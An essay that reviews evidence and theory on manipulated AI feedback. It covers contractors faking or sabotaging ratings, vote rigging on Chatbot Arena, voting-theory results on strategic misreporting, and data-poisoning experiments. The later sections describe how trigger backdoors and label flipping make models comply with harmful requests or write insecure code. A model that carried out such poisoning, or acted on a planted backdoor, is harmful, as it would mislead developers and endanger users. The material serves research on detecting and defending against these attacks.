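The best recent evidence about paid raters is *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published in September by the technology news site 404 Media. It reported from leaked documents that people were reading real ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models. Hundreds of contractors on the project rate and criticise ChatGPT's responses, checking among other things that they are not too sycophantic.

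Eight days later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors had lost their jobs for having AI do this kind of work. The article draws on internal documents and on three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects, two of whom said people had been dismissed. One contractor admitted using AI and provided what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

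These contractors faked their work, but nothing in the report suggests that they wanted to steer ChatGPT. The contractor who admitted doing so "needed a little boost" and took no joy in the job. Their feedback could still harm training more than random clicking would, because contractors who consult the same chatbot tend to share its mistakes, and the reward model may learn those mistakes as human preferences.

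According to one of the documents, people who review contractors' work should not use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They are told not to explain their suspicions to the contractor, who could then hide the signs. Most of these clues are in the written comments, so a contractor who only has to choose between two answers would be much harder to catch if they let an AI choose and waited a minute before clicking.

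The report doesn't establish how common this is. One contractor said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, and some of the projects have more than ten thousand contractors, but nobody gave a rate. In an older study, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) tried to measure the habit among crowd workers paid to summarise medical abstracts. Their classifier gave 21 of the 46 summaries at least a 50% chance of having been written by ChatGPT, and 15 of those at least a 98% chance. The sample was small, and it is more tempting to hand over writing a summary than choosing between two answers.

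Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies. The contractor sometimes chose outputs at random without reading them, and sometimes deliberately chose the worst one to sabotage the training. Choosing at random is careless, but the sabotage counts as poisoning. It was a crude form of poisoning, since the contractor wanted the models to be worse in general and had no particular answer in mind. Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026), a summary of Cox's article, reports that the contractor doubted how much difference this made when hundreds of others were rating too.

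Here a contractor whose job was to supply preference ratings directly admits to giving false ones on purpose. The contractor is a single anonymous source and named no company in the published account, so the admission doesn't show that anyone sabotaged ChatGPT in particular.

### Tay and the poisoning of web text

The best-known case of people corrupting a chatbot is older than RLHF. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its conversations, on Twitter. Within a day users had it posting racist abuse, and Microsoft took it down. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users who had exploited a vulnerability.

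Tay is good evidence about motive, because its attackers had no commercial interest in what it said and many seem to have done it for fun. It is weaker evidence about training, because users could make Tay repeat a sentence by telling it to, so some of its worst messages required no learning. No one rated its answers, either. A modern assistant doesn't usually change its behaviour for everyone as soon as a user says something vile to it, and the developer can inspect feedback before training on it.

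Some activists now try to damage AI models, but they target the text used in early training rather than the ratings that come later. *The Register* reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to link to corrupted material so that programs gathering training data will pick it up. *Mess AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges people to produce as much bad data as possible to slow AI development and prevent superintelligence. It argues that a pause on AI requires perfect coordination, while anyone can spread bad data alone.

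According to the post, this is already happening on a large scale, but a call to action is poor evidence of how often people act on it. The post does show that some people want AI systems to fail altogether, and no voting rule would give them a reason to be honest. They could manipulate ratings as easily as web pages. So far their published plans concern web text, so the plans are examples of poisoning but not evidence of manipulated ratings.

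### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Researchers have studied false votes most closely on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models. A visitor types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. The site then fits the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes, which gives each model a single score, whereas a reward model scores each output. Chatbot Arena had collected more than two million votes by October 2024.

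A high rank is good publicity, so developers and their admirers have a reason to cheat. Anonymity should stop them, since they can't favour a model they can't recognise. But *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) showed that models are easy to recognise. The researchers collected answers from 22 models to the same prompts and trained a simple classifier on little more than which words each model used. With well-chosen prompts, it was more than 95% accurate at telling whether an answer came from a given model, for most of the models tested. An attacker can therefore keep submitting prompts until the favoured model turns up, and then vote for it.

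Most of an attacker's work is submitting prompts until chances to cast false votes come up. In one simulation, raising the fifth-ranked model to fourth took 322 false votes and 18,000 prompts. Raising it to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 prompts.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to use the rest of the prompts. Bradley-Terry fits all the scores together, so a vote between two models can change the position of a third. For example, the attacker's model may be just behind a rival when the site pairs that rival with another model. If the attacker votes for the other model, the rival's score falls, and the attacker's model may move ahead of it without answering the prompt.

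They tested this on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. When the attacker knew every model's identity and cast 20,000 new votes, the method raised a model by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for voting only when the favoured model appeared. The gains were in the lower half of the table, roughly from 92nd place to 82nd. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the attacker had to guess identities. The average gain was then 5 places with the full voting history and 3 with only the published scores. Min and colleagues also report that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, though the larger gains took thousands.

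One defence they tried, suspending users who kept giving the same response, removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, in which the attacker abstains whenever the favoured model is missing. Another discarded any vote for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, based on past results, but their better attacks still raised the favoured model by at least 6 places. A filter like this also discards honest votes from people who preferred the weaker model's answer.

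Zhao and colleagues compared rigged votes with careless ones, using 55,000 real votes on 64 models. They first replaced 10% of the votes with random ones. A model from the French company Mistral fell from 36th to 41st, one of Meta's Llama models rose from 39th to 34th, and another stayed where it was. When the 10% instead went to whichever model an attacker wanted to promote, all three rose, the Mistral model to 29th. Careless votes can move a model as far as a modest attack does, but they can move it up or down without anyone choosing which. Ten per cent is a very large share for an attacker to control, but Zhao and colleagues justified it by pointing out that the site shows newly released models more often.

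A ranking can also mislead when every vote is honest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every hundred thousand, can change which models rank highest. A small amount of cheating can therefore change the result, but a surprising change at the top isn't good evidence that anyone cheated.

Companies have found another way to gain rank without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose to publish only their best result. This is an example of regressional Goodhart. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the true level. The company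 has exploited the measure, but the visitors' votes reflect their real preferences.

It is harder to tell whether anyone has rigged the votes in earnest. On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues sent Chatbot Arena 100 automated queries and got votes past its checks for bots, choosing "tie" each time to avoid distorting the ranking. But in a note included in the paper by Huang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. The site already limited how often people could vote and looked for suspicious users, and it was adding logins and further checks.

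The note dates from January 2025, and a site can only know about the attempts it detects. People also bet money on which company's model will lead the ranking, and one anonymous poster has since claimed to have made thousands of dollars by rigging votes to win such bets. The site replied that its defences would have stopped the attack. Neither account is conclusive, but the bets give people outside the AI industry a reason to rig votes.

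Chatbot Arena's votes rank finished models, so a rigged vote doesn't by itself change how any assistant behaves. It could do so indirectly, because researchers also use the site's published votes to train and test reward models, as Zhao and colleagues note. None of these experiments tested whether false votes had that effect.

### People who know that they are teaching a machine

Unlike leaked documents and leaderboards, experiments can show how the same kind of person behaves with and without a reason to shape what a system learns. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything, so someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero.

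In five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, participants responded to offers from other people or from an AI. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make offers. Those participants rejected unfair offers more often than the others, giving up real money to teach the AI to be fair, even when they would never face that AI. When they returned for a second session and learned that their choices no longer trained anything, they still rejected more unfair offers.

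Unlike the landlord, these people paid to make the AI fairer for strangers. Whether they manipulated the training depends on what the developer wanted to learn. If it wanted to predict how people normally play, their choices were misleading, and an AI trained on them would overestimate how often people turn down a low offer. If it wanted to know what people consider fair, they may have given a more accurate answer than usual. Ratings of assistants have the same ambiguity. A user who presses thumbs-down may mean "I didn't like this" or "you shouldn't say this to people", and the developer can't tell which from the rating alone.

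Participants first acted differently for the AI's benefit, and by the second session the new behaviour seems to have become a habit. A developer who collected data only in that session would see consistent behaviour and no sign that an earlier round of training had changed it.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) studied a more self-interested motive in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They built a music player and told some participants that its recommendations depended mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that they depended mainly on listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they adjusted their behaviour on real platforms to influence what they would see later. Some ignored things they enjoyed because they didn't want to see too much of them.

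Ignoring a song you like so that the system won't play ten more like it is a small case of strategic misreporting, because you misstate your preference about one song to get a playlist you prefer. People can send false signals like this without malice or much calculation, as long as they have a rough idea of how the system works and care about the result.

People probably have less motive to fake feedback to an AI assistant than to a music service. A music service adjusts to each listener, who hears the result within minutes. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer goes into a pool with many others and may affect a model released months later, so an ordinary user has little to gain from faking one. An assistant that remembers what each user tells it is more like the music service. Organised groups and people with many accounts also have more to gain, because they can submit enough ratings to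 change the combined result.

Neither experiment measured how often people distort ratings of an assistant's answers. In both, the researchers drew attention to the training or the algorithm, whereas many chatbot users may not know that their votes train anything. The survey answers are also self-reported. The experiments undermine the assumption that people report the same preferences whether or not they know a machine is learning from them, but they don't show that users lie about which answers are helpful.

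### Confirmed cases in major models

No major developer appears to have publicly confirmed that someone changed the behaviour of one of its models by deliberately manipulating its preference training. Meta's researchers came closest when they remarked that feedback from users is occasionally adversarial, but they did not report that anyone had succeeded in steering the chatbot. OpenAI said that user votes contributed to the problems with the GPT-4o update it withdrew, but it did not suggest that the voters had lied.

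Developers' silence is weak evidence that no one has manipulated their feedback. A careful attacker's votes look like ordinary disagreement, a company that found such votes would have commercial reasons not to disclose them, and the attacker would also want to keep them secret. But such attacks might also be rare, because most users never rate anything and a single false vote gains the person who casts it almost nothing.

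The confirmed cases of distortion mostly involve people who wanted to get paid for less work. The public evidence that people deliberately lie about which answers are better consists of one anonymous contractor's admission and a disputed boast about a leaderboard. Developers could publish how many ratings they discard as suspicious, and why, which would give a lower bound on how often people try to manipulate feedback.

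## Why a rater can gain by misreporting

There is little public evidence that people lie when they rate an assistant's answers, but some of them would gain by lying. Developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons, so raters are like voters in an election, who can sometimes get a result they prefer by misstating what they want.

### A reward model counts votes

If tenants like an answer and landlords dislike it, the reward model still has to give it a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or how they interpreted the instructions. They proved a theorem about how the Bradley-Terry fit combines choices that depend on hidden context.

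The theorem relies on a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an 18th-century French mathematician. Under Borda's rule each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it. For outputs, the equivalent quantity is

Borda count of A = the average share of comparisons that A wins against each other output

According to the theorem, Bradley-Terry gives A a higher score than B exactly when A has the higher Borda count. Training an assistant to maximise the score therefore trains it to give the answer that wins a Borda election among the raters.

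The reason lies in what the best fit has to achieve. If the formula predicted fewer wins for A than A really had, raising A's score would improve the fit, so at the best fit the predicted wins match the actual ones. For an output with score x, the predicted wins are

H(x) = the sum, over all outputs c, of 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − r(c))))

where r(c) is the score of output c. (The sum includes the output's comparison with itself, which adds one half for every output and so changes nothing.) H gets larger as x gets larger, so an output with more wins must have a higher score.

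The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give any output any score. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, because otherwise an output that won every comparison would get an infinite score. In real training, data is limited, comparisons are spread unevenly, and the reward model is a neural network that tends to give similar outputs similar scores, so it will follow the Borda count only roughly.

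A Borda election ignores how much each voter cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families and lose 1 unit of benefit by reading a few irrelevant lines, while the other 20% gain 50. Including the information benefits users by 9.2 units on average, but they vote against it 80 to 20, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

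More data wouldn't solve this. The same researchers proved that no deterministic method that learns only from comparisons can always rank outputs by their average benefit. Their remedy, distributional preference learning, mainly helps developers notice such disagreements. A low-income student who wants their preference to count for more can't say so in a single comparison, but can change their answers to other comparisons.

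### Burying a rival answer

Suppose five people judge three answers to a tenant who wants a deposit back. Answer A says to ask the landlord for an itemised list of deductions, B says to wait for the landlord's decision, and C says to hire a lawyer at once. Three of the judges are tenants, who rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and two are landlords, who rank them B, A, C. The tenants put C last because lawyers are expensive, and the landlords because they don't want to face one. Each person compares every pair once, which makes 15 comparisons.

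| | Everyone is honest | The landlords report B, C, A |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 |
| A against C | 5 to 0 | 3 to 2 |
| B against C | 5 to 0 | 5 to 0 |
| Total wins | A 8, B 7, C 0 | A 6, B 7, C 2 |

If everyone is honest, A beats B by 8 wins to 7. If the landlords claim to prefer the lawyer to the itemised list, B wins 7 to 6 and the landlords get the answer they wanted. Voting theorists call this burying.

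The landlords changed only two of the 15 reports, and neither compared A with B. The tenants still win that comparison 3 to 2. But when the landlords lie, the best Bradley-Terry fit puts B about 0.31 points above A, and so predicts that 58% of raters prefer B, although 60% of the reports on that pair favor A. A developer who looked for dishonest votes between A and B, the comparison people actually disagree about, would find none.

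If the developer offered only A and B, no rater could gain by lying, because voting for the answer you like less can only help it win. The same is true of each "which of these two is better?" question taken alone. A rater can gain by lying when the answers to these questions are added together into one score per output.

It grows with the number of outputs, because a liar can bury a rival under more of them. Suppose there are m outputs, everyone agrees that A and B are the best two, and a share q of raters prefers B. If they report honestly, A leads B by (1 − 2q) wins per rater. If they all move A to the bottom of their rankings, A loses another q × (m − 2) wins per rater, while B loses nothing. B therefore wins whenever

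q × (m − 2) > 1 − 2q, which simplifies to q > 1/m

When raters rank three outputs, a dishonest minority of just over a third can beat an honest majority. The share needed falls to just over a quarter with four outputs and just over 11% with nine. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, although the study's data didn't meet the calculation's other conditions.

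Lecture slides by Nisarg Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, give an example with three voters and four candidates in which one voter gains by misreporting. They also quote Borda's reply to critics who had noticed the problem: "My scheme is intended only for honest men!"

### Exaggerating a preference

A developer could try to avoid the weaknesses of a Borda election by keeping each rater's comparisons separate, estimating how much each output benefits each rater, and choosing the output with the greatest total benefit. This could protect the low-income students, because the total would reflect the size of their gain. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods of this kind aren't strategyproof either.

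Their simplest example has two raters and two outputs. Each output has two features, such as how much it helps tenants and how much it helps landlords. Each rater has a weight for each feature, and a rater's benefit from an output is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that rater's weight for it. Output a has features (1/2, 1/2) and output b has features (3/4, 0). The first rater's true weights are (1, 0) and the second rater's are (0, 1).

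| | Benefit of a | Benefit of b |
|---|---|---|
| First rater, true weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second rater, true weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 3/4 |
| First rater, reported weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total after the false report | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both are honest, the method chooses a. The first rater doesn't care about the second feature, but can pretend to dislike it by reporting the weights (1, −1). The reported benefit of a then falls to 0, and the method chooses b. The first rater's true benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but the second rater loses 1/2, so the lie makes the pair worse off overall.

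Some methods try to treat minorities more fairly by looking at the rater who benefits least. One of them, MaxMin-RLHF, chooses the output whose lowest benefit to any rater is highest. The same lie also works against this method if the second rater's weights are (1/2, 1/2) instead. When both raters report honestly, the lowest benefit is 1/2 for a and 3/8 for b, so the method chooses a. After the false report, a appears to give the first rater nothing, so the method chooses b. The rule is meant to protect raters who would otherwise do badly, so a rater can exploit it by pretending to be one of them.

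The damage can be far greater than the liar's gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a single strategic rater can cause an arbitrarily large loss of social welfare, the average benefit to all raters judged by their true preferences. In a numerical example of their construction, ten raters care slightly about one feature, with a weight of 0.1 each. An eleventh cares only about a second feature, with a weight of 1. Output a has 0.9999 of the first feature and nothing else. Output b has 0.01 of the second feature and 0.99995 of a third, which nobody cares about.

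Output a has a true total benefit of 0.9999 and b has 0.01, so the method chooses a if every rater reports honestly. But the eleventh rater gets nothing from a. If this rater claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1, b's reported total rises to 0.99995, just above a's, and the method chooses b. The rater gains 0.01, while the group gets only 1% of the benefit it would have had from a. Making b's second feature smaller brings that percentage as close to zero as one likes.

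Raters don't normally type in weights, but they can exaggerate a preference in the same way through their comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the more strongly a rater prefers an output, the more consistently they choose it. Each of the ten honest raters would choose a over b about 52% of the time. The eleventh would honestly choose b about 50% of the time, but misreports by choosing it 73% of the time.

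This construction depends on one rater who reports a strong preference outweighing ten who report weak ones. A method that counts strength of preference gives raters a reason to exaggerate. If the method gave every rater the same total weight, the liar would lose by about ten to one. But equal weights would also discard the honest information that low-income students care more about the grant than their richer classmates do, which was the reason for estimating benefits separately.

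### Why a cleverer voting rule doesn't help

These examples might seem to call for a better rule. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that there is a limit to what any rule can do. The result is now called the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, because Satterthwaite (1974), in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, reached it independently. It concerns rules that take a ranking from every voter and select a single winner without using chance. Every such rule has at least one of three properties:

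1. In some situation, a voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.
2. One voter is a dictator, who always gets their first choice among the possible outcomes.
3. No more than two outcomes can ever win.

A dictator has no reason to lie, and nobody else can affect the outcome by lying. With two outcomes, nobody can gain by lying in a majority vote, for the same reason that the choice between A and B was safe above. A developer who wants to learn from many people and choose among more than two answers has to accept that someone may be able to gain by lying.

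Replacing rankings with stars or thumbs does not help either. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) derives the voting result from a more general theorem about game forms, which are procedures that turn people's actions, of any kind, into an outcome. Only a trivial game form can guarantee that everyone, whatever they want, has an action that is best regardless of what the others do. In any other procedure, people sometimes have to guess how others will act before deciding what to report.

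Voting rules that use chance matter for an AI assistant, which usually gives each possible answer some probability rather than always giving the same one. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes two that are strategyproof. Under one, everyone puts a ballot in a hat, and the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot wins. Under the other, the organisers draw two candidates at random and hold a majority vote between them.

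These rules give people no reason to lie, but a developer wouldn't want to use either. The first would train the assistant to please one randomly chosen rater. The second would usually compare two mediocre answers and ignore a better one that hadn't been drawn. Gibbard proved that when ballots rank the alternatives without ties, every strategyproof rule that uses chance is a random mixture of rules that each either depend on a single voter's ballot or restrict the result to a fixed pair of outcomes. He judged such mixtures "grossly defective" ways of making a community's decisions.

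### What guaranteed honesty costs

A developer might still accept a crude rule in return for honest reports, but that could reduce social welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that, in the worst case, any strategyproof RLHF method reaches only 1/k of the best possible social welfare, where k is the number of raters, so ten raters would mean a tenth of the best possible.

The proof turns a training method into an election so that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies. It starts with any strategyproof method that doesn't use chance and treats each candidate in the election as an output. Each voter becomes a rater who values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1, say 0.99, and all the others at close to 0, in the order of the voter's ranking. The output the method chooses wins the election. Since no rater can gain by lying to the method, no voter can gain by lying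 in the election. According to the theorem, the election must have a dictator or be limited to two possible winners.

Suppose the method has a dictator, who ranks X first and Y second, while the other nine raters rank Y first and X last. The method chooses X, which has a total benefit of 1. Choosing Y would have given 1 to each of the nine and 0.99 to the dictator, a total of 9.99. The method therefore achieves about a tenth of the possible benefit.

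Now suppose that only X and Y can ever win. If all ten raters rank two other outputs first and second, the method must still choose X or Y, which is worth almost nothing to anyone, when it could have achieved a total of 10. This is even worse than a dictator. Every strategyproof method that doesn't use chance therefore has a case in which it achieves about 1/k of the best result, or less.

Using chance to select an output doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each of the ten raters has a different favourite, but all of them have the same second choice, valued at 0.99. Picking one rater's ballot at random selects that rater's favourite, which is worth about 1 in total across the ten raters, while the shared second choice is worth 9.9. Drawing two outputs at random and holding a vote between them would select the shared choice if it were drawn, but with 1,000 possible outputs the chance of that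 is one in 500. The proof for methods that use chance relies on a case like this one and on Gibbard's theorem about lotteries.

In both halves of the argument, a strategyproof method misses a compromise that would suit nearly everyone. An assistant answering the public has to find such compromises all the time. For example, raters who each want a slightly different answer about deposits may all be fairly happy with the same clear summary of the law.

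### How much the results matter in practice

The 1/k bound describes the worst case, and raters usually have more in common than the ones in the proof. OpenAI's contractors, for example, agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. When people want similar things, even a dictator's favourite answer serves the others fairly well, and raters have little reason to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of voting theory in machine learning, points out that worst-case guarantees can rule out methods that do well on realistic data. But it also warns that analytical guarantees can fail badly once people adapt their behaviour to the system.

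The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem likewise proves that a profitable lie exists in some situation, but not how often such situations arise. In the deposit example, the landlords could win because they made up more than a third of the raters. If only one of the five raters had been a landlord, A would have led by 9 wins to 6, and burying it would have reduced its total only to 8.

A rater also needs to know something about the other reports, because a lie can backfire. Suppose the two landlords have misjudged the tenants, two of whom rank the answers A, C, B and one C, A, B. If the landlords are honest, A wins with 7 comparisons, against 4 each for B and C. If they rank A last as before, C wins with 6, against 5 for A and 4 for B. The assistant then tells every tenant to hire a lawyer at once, which is the result the landlords wanted least.

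Raters almost never see one another's reports, and this uncertainty probably deters some careful calculation about how to misreport. But the assistant's current answers reduce the uncertainty by giving raters a good idea of what other people have rewarded. A landlord who keeps getting answer A can guess that A is the main rival to the answer they prefer.

The theorems also assume that raters care what the system learns, and many paid annotators probably don't. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model an annotator as choosing how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully. An annotator with no opinion about deposits is tempted to skip the effort, and a different voting rule wouldn't change that. But the same annotator may have strong views about politics or religion and misreport only on those topics.

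Each rater has less influence when there are more raters. If a million raters divide evenly between two answers and one of them switches to the other answer, the fitted gap between the answers' scores changes by about 0.000004.

The more raters there are, the worse the results of a method that guarantees honesty can be. With a million raters, each has only a tiny incentive to lie, but an exactly strategyproof method could in the worst case achieve a millionth of the best result. It is more sensible to allow that small incentive than to accept such a loss, and the median method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose is only approximately strategyproof.

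Having many raters protects much less against groups than against individuals. The condition q > 1/m depends on the share of raters who lie, so it is the same for five raters as for five million. A strategyproof rule, as defined here, also only prevents a rater from gaining by lying alone. A landlords' association whose members all rate the same answer low could succeed under a rule that gives no single member a reason to lie.

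The number of raters who influence a particular answer may also be much smaller than the total. OpenAI relied on about 40 contractors, so each provided on average a fortieth of the evidence about what counts as helpful. On an unusual question, such as deposits for houseboats, two or three raters might provide nearly all of the evidence, and one of them might own houseboats and have a stake in the answer.

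## How few dishonest ratings are enough

The number of false ratings an attacker needs depends partly on how many honest ratings there are to outweigh. Suppose 1,000 people compare two answers about deposits, A and B, and 730 prefer A. An attacker who wants B to get more votes needs 461 false ones. If 100,000 people vote in the same proportions, the attacker needs 46,001. But if nobody else has compared answers about deposits for houseboats, one false vote decides which answer looks better, no matter how many ratings the developer has collected on other subjects.

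This arithmetic is more complicated for a language model because training it on one question also changes its answers to others. Honest votes about flats may protect the answers about houseboats from false votes, or the false votes may spoil the answers about flats as well. Researchers measure such effects by planting false ratings or examples in a training set, training a model on it, and counting how often the model does what the attacker wanted.

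### What an ordinary user can do by voting

Hillel and colleagues tested how much an ordinary user can change a model just by writing prompts and voting on the answers. They used prompts that led the model to give sometimes a false statement and sometimes a true one, then upvoted the false statements and downvoted the true ones. Votes have the most effect when the model could have given either answer, because upvoting an answer it was certain to give changes little.

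The researchers built a training set that imitated such votes, without involving real users. It contained 200 poisoned examples and 1,800 examples of ordinary feedback from a public collection. They then used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on this set.

Some of the false votes promoted the claim that an invented animal was real. Before training, the model chose this claim over a correct statement in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question about the animal. Its score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would not have noticed the problem.

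Each question had only two options, so a model guessing at random would pick the false claim half the time. The rise from 5% to 51% therefore took the model from reliably rejecting the claim to picking it about as often as chance. Only the 65% result shows a moderate preference for the claim.

The researchers also tested false financial headlines about real companies and institutions. The original model already chose these 34% of the time, since small models often guess on such questions. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned, the figure rose to about 81%. With 100 times as many clean examples as poisoned ones, it was still 73%.

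### Choosing a falsehood and stating one

People usually ask an assistant open questions, without a list of options, and the attack mostly failed on these. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with 10% to 40% poisoned. When they asked what the animal was, or what had happened in the markets, the model answered as it had before training. False content appeared only when they poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, and only in 16% of answers. A small attacker wouldn't supply half of all the feedback, though Hillel and colleagues expect the attack to work better with more poisoned examples.

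A user who can only prompt and vote has less influence on the model than someone who can edit its training data. When the study's researchers wrote the false answers directly into the training data, 200 of 2,000 examples were enough for the model to repeat the claims in 93% of open-ended answers. The user's votes instead train the model on unusual prompts that already contain the false statement, so it may learn to prefer the statement when someone offers it without learning to produce it unprompted.

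Insecure computer code was an exception. After 200 false votes for code that skipped a security check, the model wrote such code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than contradict what it has learned. If so, a landlord's attack might succeed more easily than the one involving the invented animal. An assistant can already write advice that favours landlords, and the false votes would only have to make it do so more often.

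The effects were also much smaller with DPO than with KTO, although the researchers describe them as comparable. They report an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended answers with DPO, compared with 51% to 65% on the same kind of multiple-choice question with KTO.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap between the answers a model prefers and the answers it writes. The researchers trained two models with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs favoured answers hostile to AI. Before training, the models preferred the hostile answer in 6.5% and 1.3% of those pairs. After training, they preferred it in about 99%, but their answers to new prompts expressed this hostility much less often.

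The researchers suggest this may be because DPO rewards a model for widening the gap between the probabilities of two answers, which doesn't directly make the preferred one likely. Suppose a model gives the attacker's answer once in 10,000 attempts and the honest answer once in 100. If training reduces these rates to once in 20,000 and once in 10,000, the attacker's answer becomes 50 times more likely relative to the honest one. This counts as progress under DPO, even though the model now gives the attacker's answer half as often.

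### Attacks that use a hidden trigger

Earlier experiments usually gave the attacker more control, including over the prompts in the training data. Many planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. A developer who tests the model without the trigger won't see that behaviour.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr planted a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests. They had to mislabel about 5% of the comparisons for the backdoor to survive both the reward model and the training that followed. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) found that poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data was enough to attack DPO, compared with at least 4% for RLHF. *PoisonBench* (2024), which compared attacks across many models, found that the attacks' effect grew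 with the share of poisoned data and that larger models weren't reliably more resistant.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied the poisoning of more than one stage of training. Before preference training, their models learned to imitate written examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Replacing 90 of these refusals (2%) with harmful answers to triggered prompts was enough for the trigger to work more than 90% of the time. Honest preference training afterwards reduced this rate to almost zero, but it suppressed the backdoor without removing it, and a small amount of poisoned preference data brought it back.

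The results for DPO on their smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, show how the two stages combine:

| Share of refusals poisoned | Share of preference pairs poisoned | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker does better by corrupting 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs than by corrupting 1.5% of the preference pairs. They treat these as equal amounts, but the percentages are of different data sets, and 0.5% of the refusals is only about 22 examples. The result is still worrying for a developer, because those 22 examples made up for a noticeable share of false preferences at the next stage.

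With RLHF, the attack worked only if both the imitation stage and the reward model were poisoned. Mislabelling 5% of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect alone, but in the larger models it revived a backdoor planted during the imitation stage. Even the combined attack failed on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Both kinds of poisoning are probably needed because a reward model can only reinforce answers that the assistant gives during training. Without the earlier poisoning, the assistant rarely gives harmful answers.

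A single paid annotator at a small operation could supply shares like these. OpenAI's 40 or so contractors each supplied 2.5% of the comparisons on average, which is more than the 2% that was enough for DPO here, but less than the 4% or 5% needed in the earlier attacks on RLHF. However, an annotator who rates outputs for other people's prompts can't insert a trigger and can only lie about which output is better.

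### Choosing which labels to flip

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied an annotator who can reverse preferences but not change the prompts or outputs. They assumed a reward model that describes each output by a fixed list of numerical features and gives each feature a weight. When the developer fits the weights, the labels affect the result only through one total per feature. Different sets of false labels can therefore produce the same reward model, and an attacker can pick the smallest set.

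Suppose the only feature is the number of legal citations, and raters prefer the answer with more citations in five comparisons. In four of them the answers differ by one citation, and in the fifth they differ by four. One false rating in the fifth comparison would change the total citation difference between preferred and rejected answers by as much as false ratings in all four of the others.

Kusaka and colleagues proved that an attacker can often achieve the same effect as a given attack by flipping fewer labels. The reduction tends to be greatest when the reward model has few features compared with the number of comparisons, which is common in practice. However, their theory assumes an unusually powerful attacker, who sees the whole labelled data set and can adjust the probability of each label by any amount. An annotator who sees only their own tasks would find it much harder to choose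 the best labels to flip.

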